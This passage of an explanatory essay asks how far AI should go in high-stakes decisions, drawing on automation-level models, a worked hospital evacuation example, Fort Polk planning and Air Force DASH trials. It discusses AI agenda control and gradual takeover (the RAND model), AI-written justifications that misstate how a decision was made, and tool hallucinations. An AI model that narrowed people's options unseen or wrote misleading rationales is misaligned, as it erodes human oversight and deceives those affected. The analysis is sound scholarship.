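# AI as Analyst or AI as Adviser: Where to Draw the Line in High-Stakes Decisions

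## The parts of a decision and what AI can do in each

A decision-support system is software that informs a human decision but does not carry it out. The first ones ran on rules that experts wrote by hand. Later ones used statistical models, trained on past cases, to predict outcomes such as which patients would get worse overnight. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have greatly broadened the category. One program can now summarise a case file, suggest what to do about it, rank the suggestions and draft the letter that explains the outcome. Hospitals, courts, lenders, armed forces and government offices all use decision-support software, usually on the understanding that a person makes the final decision.

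People disagree about which parts of the work should stay with humans even then. The disagreement is hard to follow in everyday language because "support", "advice" and "analysis" mean different tasks to different speakers. The research literature is not much clearer. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers in which a language model supported a human decision and found 17 distinct roles for the model, from checking facts to arguing against the majority in a group.

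### Eight steps

Most important decisions involve eight kinds of work: gathering facts, interpreting them, framing the problem, listing options, setting trade-off weights, ranking, choosing and justifying. People move back and forth between them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how intensive-care doctors decide on treatment and found that their reasoning was far from a straight line from evidence to plan. Separating the steps is still useful because a machine can do one of them without doing the rest.

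Gathering means getting the relevant records into one place. Software does this by searching documents, transcribing conversations or merging data feeds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that military systems take in sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply records and social media posts.

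Interpreting turns the records into a judgement about what is going on, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a risk score. Sivaraman and colleagues built software prototypes for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. For each patient, the software searched hospital records for similar past patients and used them to identify unusual features of the case and estimate how likely the patient was to die during the hospital stay.

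Framing defines the problem by setting the question, the goal, the loss and the baseline. A few AI systems do this openly, in a role that Chappidi and colleagues call the "formalizer". In one, a business user discusses a planning problem with ChatGPT, which turns the conversation into a mathematical formula and code for an optimisation program to solve. Only three of the 113 papers fall into this category. Much more framing happens without being labelled as such, because any person or machine that writes a one-page summary has to decide what the summary is about.

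Listing options produces the option set, the alternatives that reach the person who decides. One established method, Question–Option–Criteria, breaks a problem into a question, possible answers, and weighted criteria for judging them. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes a version in which AI agents, each representing a different stakeholder, supply the options and criteria. A person or system must then merge the agents' lists, and options can drop out at that step too.

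A trade-off weight is how much of one good a decision rule will give up for another. A city that accepts slower ambulances in return for quieter streets has such a weight, whether or not anybody wrote it down. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had language models produce the weights explicitly. The analytic hierarchy process is a decision method from 1980 that works by comparing criteria two at a time (does impartiality matter more than compliance with the law, and by how much?) and converting the answers into a weight for each criterion. Every option *a* then gets a total:

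score(*a*) = w₁ · s₁(*a*) + w₂ · s₂(*a*) + … + wₘ · sₘ(*a*)

Here s₁(*a*) is how well option *a* does on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on through all *m* criteria. The option with the highest total ranks first.

Once the scores and weights are in place, ranking is arithmetic. The result is a recommendation, which names one option as best or ranks the options by merit. Han and colleagues automated the whole sequence. In one version, one AI agent generated the criteria, a second generated the weights, and a third produced the scores, the winner and a written explanation. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, accuracy on a set of legal questions rose from 73.3% with ordinary prompting to 81.7% with the best version of the method. Two other small models, from Meta and Mistral, did worse with some versions than without the method.

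Choosing commits somebody to an option, and in decision support a person does this by definition. Justification, formally the last step, gives the reasons for a decision to those affected, to superiors or to a court, on behalf of an institution or official. Language models write reasons fluently. In 19 of the papers that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed, a model explained its own prediction, but many of the studies of such explanations never checked whether the stated reasons matched how the model reached its output.

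### Analytical support and proposing

Most of what AI can do in a decision is either analytical support or proposing. *Analytical support* is AI output that gathers, organises, summarises or checks information, or tests assumptions, without telling anyone what to do. *Proposing* is AI output that supplies options, ranks them, sets the trade-offs between them or writes the case for one. Proposing is therefore broader than recommending. An alphabetical list of three treatment plans is a proposal even if it recommends none of them, because the software selected which plans to include.

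Much research deals only with AI that recommends a choice. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls the usual design "recommendation-centric", meaning that the software delivers a finished answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Zhang worked with airline pilots on deciding where to divert a flight, and favours software that helps with the process leading up to the choice and holds back any recommendation until late. Such a system might provide analytical support for most of a flight and make a recommendation only near the end.

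Some outputs are analytical support in form but come very close to proposals in use. The sepsis prototypes contained eight kinds of information. Two described the patient, two gave risks, two reported what other doctors had done in similar cases, and two concerned plans, one only mentioning a treatment and the other presenting one as best. On one screen, a doctor could select a treatment and see the patient's risk under it. The screen never named a best plan, but Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a doctor could infer the recommendation when the risk was significantly lower under one treatment than under the others.

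Framing belongs to neither category in particular. Whoever summarises the evidence has to frame the problem first, and so does whoever lists the options.

### The stages-of-automation model

Engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had a breakdown of this kind long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. In its later and better-known wording, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time. From level 7 up, the computer acts by itself and the levels differ in how much the human hears afterwards, until at level 10 the human has no part.

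One ladder cannot describe a machine that collects all the data and has no part in the choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four stages, each with a level of its own:

- *Information acquisition* is sensing and collecting. A low level might be a motor that turns a radar dish. A high level is a filter that removes some data before the operator sees anything.
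- *Information analysis* is inference from the data. A low level extends a trend line, and a high level combines many readings into one number.
- *Decision selection* is picking among alternatives. The ten-level ladder fits this stage best.
- *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice.

A system then has a profile, with a level of automation for each stage, instead of a single grade. A warning light that combines a dozen engine readings is highly automated in analysis but not automated in decision selection. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a profile first by its effects on the operator (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They reasoned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Other researchers have since tested this by comparing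 the errors people make when different stages are automated.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, apply the model to current AI tools. They argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it, so the person starts from the software's conclusion and works backwards. Their argument is conceptual and not tested by an experiment of their own, but it identifies a real ambiguity in the word "support". *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) uses the word broadly, applying low-, medium- and high-level "decision support" to AI that offers many options, a few options and one option, respectively. Schemes for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, now tend to name levels after the human's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026)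 adopts one in which the user may be an operator who directs every action or, several levels up, an approver whose permission the agent seeks only in specified risky situations.

The eight steps and the four stages line up only in part.

| Step | Stage in the 2000 model | Type of AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Information acquisition | Analytical support |
| Interpreting | Information analysis | Analytical support |
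| Framing | No separate stage | Part of both |
| Listing options | Decision selection | Proposing |
| Setting trade-off weights | No separate stage | Proposing |
| Ranking | Decision selection | Proposing |
| Choosing | Decision selection | Neither: the software would be deciding |
| Justifying | No separate stage | Proposing, if it argues for one option |

The gaps matter a great deal in a courtroom or a ministry, where people argue about the goals, and less in a cockpit, where airlines and regulators have mostly settled them before take-off.

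### What a human final decision covers

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added, according to DefenseScoop, that AI tools sift vast amounts of data so that leaders can "cut through the noise". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has similarly promised that "humans make decisions". ABC 17 News reported his promise alongside accounts from people familiar with the operations, who said that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, had flagged potential targets for commanders.

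Both statements can be true because they concern different steps. In the terms of the 2000 model, the promise limits the level of automation in decision selection, where the computer may suggest an action but may not act without approval. It does not limit automation in acquisition or analysis, nor does it restrict how many suggestions reach the commander or how the software picks them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how this can work for an officer in charge of artillery and missile fire. The system reports likely threats, passes on their priority for engagement and suggests which units are best placed to engage, and the officer then decides.

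The same study reports that a 20-person team in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the US military's main decision-support software, the Maven Smart System, did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Few of those 2,000 can have had the authority to approve a strike. Most of the labour that disappeared must have been the finding, checking, sorting and matching done before a decision, and a rule about final decisions would not have applied to it.

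The person with the final say may also have less control in practice than on an organisation chart. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. A person with this bias still makes every final decision.

### An invented example: the hospital and the flood

Suppose a hospital stands beside a rising river that has a 20% chance of flooding. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The director has three plans. Full evacuation would cause 4 expected deaths in transfer. Partial evacuation would cause 2 expected deaths in transfer, and another 12 if the river floods. Staying put would cause no deaths in transfer, but 30 if the river floods.

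A one-in-five chance of 12 deaths is 2.4 expected deaths, and a one-in-five chance of 30 is 6. The director still has to decide how much a death caused by moving a patient counts relative to a death caused by flooding. If a flood death counts as 1 and a death from moving a patient counts as *w*, the best option is the one with the lowest harm score: 4*w* for full evacuation, 2*w* + 2.4 for partial evacuation or 6 for staying.

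| Weight on transfer deaths | Full evacuation | Partial evacuation | Staying | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | Full evacuation |
| w = 1.5 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 | Partial evacuation |
| w = 2 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | Staying |

The plan changes at *w* = 1.2 and again at *w* = 1.8. Nothing about the river or the patients differs between the rows.

With *w* = 1, all deaths count equally and the hospital minimises the expected number of deaths. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will want a higher *w*. Someone else will object that at *w* = 2 the hospital accepts six expected deaths when it could have had four. Flood data cannot settle this disagreement, so someone has to choose *w*. That might be the director, an ethics committee, the company that sold the software, or a language model asked to "balance the risks", in which case the number may never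 be displayed.

The method that Han and colleagues automated would at least make it explicit. Asked to compare the two kinds of death, a model might rate transfer deaths as 1.5 times as important. The method converts this into weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and partial evacuation ranks first. The method also checks for contradictions, such as rating A above B, B above C and C above A. When pairs of law students supplied criteria and weights for the legal questions, the researchers had to discard 12 of 20 sets as invalid or inconsistent. But the check tests only whether judgements agree with each other. With two criteria there is only one comparison, so 1, 1.5 and 2 all pass. The accuracy gain on legal questions doesn't help much either, because it was measured against an answer key, which *w* lacks.

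If *w* = 1.5 and nobody lists partial evacuation, the best plan is missing and the other two tie at 6. Anything might break the tie, including the order of the plans on the page, their wording, or the fact that staying requires no instructions to anyone. A careful director might take the tie as a reason to look for a third plan, but a hurried one, with full authority over the decision, would make a final choice between two inferior plans. Political scientists call the power to shape an outcome by deciding which alternatives are considered *agenda control*.

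The framing of the question can also hide the middle plan, even without a bad list of options. "Should we evacuate?" is a yes-or-no question, and partial evacuation is not an obvious answer to it. The wording could also bias the answer. Chappidi and colleagues cite a finding by Cheung and colleagues that language models lean towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas. A model with that lean would tend to recommend keeping the patients in if asked "Should we evacuate?" and moving them out if asked "Should we stay?"

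The earliest steps can also change the result. If *w* stays at 1 and the chance of flooding falls from 20% to 15%, the scores become 4, 3.8 and 4.5, so partial evacuation wins. At 10% they are 4, 3.2 and 3, and staying wins. A forecasting program could therefore lead the hospital to any of the three plans through its flood estimate alone, without recommending one.

After the decision, somebody has to write to the families to explain it. Each of the three plans is best for some value of *w*, so a writer who already knows what the director chose can find a weight that supports it. If the director chose to stay put on instinct, a language model could write a sober, arithmetically correct memo about the special gravity of transfer deaths without describing how the director actually decided.

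People who accept this arithmetic can disagree about how far AI's role should extend. Some would confine AI to analytical support and leave options, weights, rankings and reasons to people. Others would let AI make proposals as long as people choose. A third group would regulate how much influence a system has on the outcome, whatever output it produces. A fourth would have people form their own view first and use AI only to challenge it.

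## The case for stopping AI at analysis

The strictest of the four positions limits AI to analytical support, but this still leaves it a great deal to do. In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford legal philosopher Ruth Chang describes a careers app that would stay within that limit. It would tell a user what share of people with a similar profile succeeded as lawyers and what share succeeded as graphic designers, and leave the decision to the user.

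In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) draws a similar line between questions of fact and questions of judgement. He would have whichever is more accurate, human or machine, read a cancer test, but he thinks immigration policy has no factual answer. Many high-stakes decisions involve both. When a frail 85-year-old has a tumour, whether it is malignant is a question of fact, but whether to operate is a question of judgement. The strict position would therefore let AI make the diagnosis but not list the treatments.

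### Power over the list of options

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Political opponents, unlike college debaters, do not agree beforehand on what the issue is, and a side that defines it has already gained a great deal. The book made agenda-setting a standard idea in the study of politics.

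Schattschneider was writing about parties and pressure groups, but his point also applies to software. In the hospital example, a program that left out partial evacuation would have defined the alternatives, whether or not anyone intended that.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this kind of power mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They start from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. A coalition is *decisive* for a choice if its members, when they agree, get their way whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs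 to them.

They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement removes people from the decision. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power of their own. AI agenda control keeps people in the decision but shapes which alternatives they see. A hypothetical committee that decides by majority vote illustrates the numerical effect of each.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Size of minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions that include an AI |
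|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Three people (disenfranchisement) | 4 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Three people and two AI systems (enfranchisement) | 16 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Five people voting on an AI's shortlist (agenda control) | 16 | 3 | 0 of 10 |

The last row matches the first. Any three people can still choose between two plans on the shortlist, so an auditor who counted only votes would find nothing wrong. The difference appears when the count includes plans the software left out. If members can vote only on what the software lists, three of them can't adopt an unlisted plan by themselves, because any coalition that could must include the software. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because the excluded options "are just not there anymore" and people would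 not know to miss them.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The five-person committee is far from that state, with ten minimal coalitions and no indispensable member. Boudreaux expects any real move toward the end state to be gradual, through thousands of delegations that each make sense. He also doubts that people could easily reverse it, because AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use that power, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be expensive.

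Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI shapes which alternatives reach people, setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, and checking whether an organisation could go back to deciding without AI. They do not ask for a ban on AI-written options. A ban needs further argument, because human deputies have always written option lists for their superiors and could abuse the job in the same way.

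An AI model may differ from a human deputy in scale. A deputy's blind spot affects the lists in one office, while a widely used model's could affect them in hundreds. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many headquarters rely on similar systems and so miss the same things. But agenda control also depends on the list being closed. A director who can add a plan is not limited to the software's options, provided that the missing plan comes to mind. Experiments, rather than Schattschneider's principle, would have to show whether a ready-made list makes that less likely.

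### When no ranking is correct

The second argument for the strict position concerns choices that no amount of information can settle, and it would hold even if every good plan were on the list. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) gives the example of a diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither better. The diner likes the pie more with whipped cream, so if the sorbet and the plain pie were equally good, the pie with cream would have to be better than the sorbet. Yet after tasting the sorbet and the pie with cream, the diner may reasonably still find neither better. The sorbet and the plain pie were therefore not equally good.

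The diner isn't missing any facts, since the only question is how the desserts taste to them. Chang's explanation is that the desserts are *on a par*, meaning they are comparable and close in value, but so different in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. She thinks careers, places to live and marriage partners are often on a par, and that flipping a coin would be the wrong way to choose between them.

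The hospital director may face a choice of this sort. Suppose that any weight on transfer deaths between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 is reasonable, and that full evacuation is best at *w* = 1 while staying put is best at *w* = 2. Now suppose that sandbags cut the expected deaths from staying from 6 to 5.8. Evacuation is still best at *w* = 1 and staying is still best at *w* = 2, so the improvement does not settle the choice. Chang treats parity as a relation in its own right, not as a result of there being several acceptable weights, but the pattern is the same.

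According to Chang, when the facts don't settle a choice, people can *commit* by putting themselves behind some feature of an option. This creates a new reason for choosing it, which she calls a will-based reason. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy then has more reason to become a philosopher than a lawyer. People can also *drift*, which means taking an option without putting themselves behind any of its features.

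When AI ranks the options, it hides the fact that a person could have chosen which one to commit to. If the software puts partial evacuation first, the director sees a finding instead of a choice about what the hospital stands for. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) makes the general point that an AI that mistakes parity for an ordinary comparison may present one career as better when the person could have committed to either. The error matters most in life-altering choices, because fundamental values tend to conflict in them. In *Ruth Chang* (Cherwell, 2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang compares such guidance to that of well-meaning parents who have decided that their child should be a doctor. The parents' choices need not be bad, but a child who followed them all would become the person the parents wanted.

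Better prediction would not solve the problem. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports Chang's view that a machine might predict how somebody would commit, but that this does not replace the act of committing. Villiger describes choices where even the prediction fails. For example, people learn what parenthood is worth to them by becoming parents, and it may change what they value. Other parents' experiences are a poor guide because there is no common scale for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, so the data an AI system would need to make the prediction doesn't exist.

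The argument is weaker for institutions than for individuals. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, extends it to companies and societies, which must decide, for example, whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. But a director who commits to a plan is committing other people's lives to it, and the patients may not care what the director chooses to stand for. A simpler reason for humans to set the weights in public decisions is that a choice made on behalf of others should come from somebody with the authority to make it.

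Liver transplant policy offers a model for dividing work between computers and people. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organ at risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies under seven distribution schemes and recorded total deaths, transport distance, regional differences in access and other outcomes. They could then rule out any policy that did worse than another on some measure and better on none. Among the remaining policies, any gain on one measure meant a loss on another, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers. Once a policy is in force, an algorithm ranks the patients each time a liver arrives, using a trade-off that people have already made. Someone who wants AI to stop strictly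 at analysis could object that this shortlist of policies is itself a set of options, although the researchers had set up the schemes before the computer ran them.

Chang herself rejects a red line that would limit machines to aiding human decisions. She calls it unfortunate, doubts that any government could enforce it worldwide, and points out that algorithms already decide who gets a mortgage. She would rather build machines that recognise hard choices and then bring people in. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project to develop such tools using simplified "toy" models. In recruitment, for instance, the software would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values mattered most. In easier cases the software could still rank the candidates, which the strict position forbids.

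Wang argues that current decision-making software can't flag hard choices. A program that maximises a single score always returns a winner or a tie. A program that maps a frontier can't tell hard choices from easy ones either, because preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake can both lie on the frontier if each does better on one measure. Wang suggests running several scoring models with different acceptable weights and reporting a hard choice when they disagree. For the original flood figures, models using weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 would each pick a different plan, and the director would see the disagreement instead of a winner. Wang has not built or tested the system.

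Wang also does not think that people should always step in. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be dangerous. This limits the strict position to decisions that leave time for thought, but those still include transplant policy and most of what a ministry does.

Parity is an argument against AI-made rankings and weights, but not against AI listing options. Villiger counts new options as a benefit because people often don't know all their alternatives. He also allows people to borrow a reason from AI-written text, as long as they reflect on it and make it their own. For example, a would-be philosopher might read that some people pursue truth regardless of its usefulness, and decide to be one of them. Villiger sets aside bias in AI systems and assumes that users can roughly judge their accuracy. A defender of the strict position can fairly reply that these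 assumptions are the ones in dispute.

### Tasks that demand wisdom

An older argument is about who is responsible for the result. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s. He was astounded when people hailed it as the beginning of automated therapy, according to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979). He published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He objected even to the correct ones, because computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

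Weizenbaum wrote that because nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" implies that a wiser machine might be given such tasks. But in a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he also held that some acts of thought belong only to humans, however intelligent machines become. Progress in AI can weaken the first claim but not the second. Angus found both claims incomplete because Weizenbaum explains at length what is wrong with calculation but never says what judgement is. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell which tasks require judgement.

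Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility is easier to apply. In another passage that Berry quotes, written in 1972, he predicted that no human would be responsible for "what the machine says" and that people would have no basis on which to challenge it. This worry is about machines that make decisions, whereas a judge who reads a recommended sentence still signs the order and often has a duty to give reasons for it. Weizenbaum's argument therefore supports the strict position only if adopting a machine's ranking involves too little thought to make a person properly responsible for the outcome.

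Military writers have developed this idea furthest, because armed forces hold commanders personally responsible for what their units do. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that designers can build political choices into a system where the commander can't see them, which breaks the chain of accountability. They also argue that command judgement develops through practice. They call its highest form *coup d'œil*, a term from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, for the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. An officer who spent a career choosing among machine-written plans would get little practice at making one, which would be a loss even if the machine's plans were good.

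### A brigade at Fort Polk

The fullest worked example comes from three US Army captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie. They served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and wrote about it in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They believe AI should support a staff and never replace a commander's judgement.

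A brigade has to turn orders from its division into orders for its own battalions. Army planners try to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest for the units below them. At Fort Polk, a brigade's staff fed the division's order into an AI tool, which extracted the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. After people checked the results, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order (an early notice of what was coming) within an hour of receiving the mission. A second tool drafted material for the mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the order requires.

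The officers then wrote the courses of action (the Army's term for candidate plans) by hand. The lead plans officer worked at the map with the commander and the operations officer, drawing on the terrain, the enemy's positions and the commander's intent. The staff did not ask the AI for a plan or use it to set the commander's intent, select the decisive operation, authorise fire, accept risk or sign orders.

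The staff used AI again once there was a plan to write down. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, the plans officer talked through a complicated defence for twenty minutes, while intelligence and fire-support officers added details. A tool transcribed the talk, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct Army format. They also used AI to update timelines and matrices as the plan changed. The brigade's executive officer had it write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

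The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours. The captains consider this much faster than most brigade staffs manage under the pressure of such a rotation. In their view, the main benefit was the time it gave the commander and staff to think.

The tools got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement) and added control measures that were not in the original order. Some of their travel time estimates were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume the output had been checked. The captains write that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous.

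The captains propose four rules for other brigades:

- Use AI heavily for extracting tasks, drafting mission analysis, turning speech into orders, producing documents and challenging the plan.
- Ban AI from writing the commander's intent, the decisive operation or anything that needs a commander's approval "without explicit human validation", and put the ban in writing before operations begin.
- Before adopting AI, set up a single authoritative version of each document, version control and named people to validate each type of product.
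- Assume that the network will fail, and rehearse planning without the tools.

As written, the ban is looser than the practice at Fort Polk. It would let AI draft the commander's intent as long as a person approved the text, though elsewhere in the article the captains say that officers can't delegate such functions to machines at all. A brigade that adopted the written rule could end up working very differently from this one.

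The evidence is also thin. The captains are describing their own work, and they give no planning times for a similar brigade without AI and no measure of whether the extra thinking time improved the plans. Their list of errors contains only those that somebody caught. Unlike a US Air Force planning experiment, the brigade didn't try AI-written courses of action, so the rotation can't show that having humans write them made the plans better. It does show that a staff can limit AI to analysis under time pressure and still work quickly.

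Army doctrine doesn't quite explain where the captains drew that line. They quote its principle that planning is "commander driven and staff supported", and they count comparing options as staff work. But the plans officer who wrote the courses of action was also on the staff, so if AI may do staff work, the principle alone does not rule out machine-written options. To rule them out, the captains need their other argument, that making a plan takes imagination, a feel for terrain and a sense of what risks the commander will accept.

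A harder problem arises in the first hour. The AI tool extracted specified tasks, which the division's order states outright, and implied tasks, which the order leaves unstated but the brigade must carry out to succeed. If an order says to seize a town on the far bank of a river, crossing the river is an implied task. Identifying implied tasks requires interpreting the mission. Suppose the tool lists the crossing but misses the need to keep the bridge open for refugees afterwards. The officers could then write every course of action themselves and still leave the refugees out of each one. Critics of the strict position argue more broadly that any filtering of information already frames the decision.

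The captains answer that people validated the work by checking the essential tasks, judging the assumptions and assessing the risks, and that the tool only changed the starting point. But they also write that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally differently" from one facing blank paragraphs. They mean this as praise for the tool, but it also suggests that the draft influenced the later work.

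A better argument for the strict position is that people can check analysis for mistakes, even though it may also shape a decision. They can compare an extracted task list with the division's order. No such document exists for a list of courses of action, so nobody can look up a plan that the machine failed to propose.

That works well for false entries, such as a control measure the tool invented, but less well for omissions. Finding a missing task means reading the whole order carefully, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A plans officer could do the same by listing the implied tasks before opening the tool's version, though the warning order might then take longer than an hour.

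## The case for letting AI propose while people choose

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the US Air Force's experiments with AI for battle management, wants software to do the job that the officers at Fort Polk kept for themselves. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, he said that a good staff officer's job is to "package the options for the general". "We want the computers to do that work", he said, so that commanders get a better "menu of decisions" sooner. On this permissive view, AI may list options, rank them and argue for one, as long as a person makes the choice and is free to reject them all.

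### What a refusal costs

People who plan under pressure tend to think of few options, lose track of data and settle on a plan before testing it. An AI-written list of options can leave things out, but it should be compared with the list a tired staff would write in twenty minutes, which can also leave things out.

A hospital director who has been awake for thirty hours, for example, might not think of partial evacuation. If that was the best plan, the hospital would miss it under a rule against AI-written options, and the only gain would be that a person wrote the list.

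The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let H be the plans that people think of, A the plans that software adds, and v(*x*) the value of plan *x*. Then

max v(*x*) over H and A together ≥ max v(*x*) over H alone

because the longer list still contains everything on the shorter one. But this guarantees only that the best plan on the list is no worse. The director might pick a different one, either because reading ten plans used up the time for thinking about them or because a bad plan was well written. So the case for AI proposals depends on software often finding better plans than people do, and on people recognising those plans when they see them. The guarantee also disappears if the AI's list replaces the human one, which is closer to what Ohlund describes. Any plan that only a person would have thought of then drops out.

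### The DASH-3 experiment

In autumn 2025, the Air Force compared human and machine plans in a Las Vegas experiment called DASH-3, the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It reported the results in January 2026. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, six company teams and one in-house team supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

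Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes the problems in the experiment. Some were standard Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as investigating an odd electromagnetic signal or protecting a broken-down, drifting Navy ship. The answer to each was a course of action that fit the commander's intent.

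People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48% of those plans viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

The people and the software had started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which covered everything from the commander's intent to spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. If half of a staff's plans would fail in a real war for reasons like this, excluding the machine's plans from consideration could get people killed.

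Ohlund also gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and most participants knew air operations far better than space, cyber or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants normally worked on classified networks with real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations so that the companies could take part. The company behind the 97% figure had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

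The headline comparison is also lopsided because it compares the best of several tools with the human participants as a group. The Air Force gave no viability figure for the other tools, so a headquarters that bought one of them might get much worse plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI output as "80% solutions" that made a good foundation.

The previous experiment, DASH-2, in which participants had to match weapons to targets, had gone less smoothly. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of one that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. DASH-3 did not show whether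 the tools had overcome this weakness, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

AI's speed can also leave commanders with far more options than they can read. In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person or a program therefore has to shorten the list. If software does it, its ranking determines which options the commander sees.

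People also spend less time on each choice. After a follow-up experiment in May 2026, Captain Adam Sochia said in a statement reported by DefenseScoop that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the AI tool they could finish five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each, including any time spent questioning the software's proposals.

### Trials at the Army's staff college

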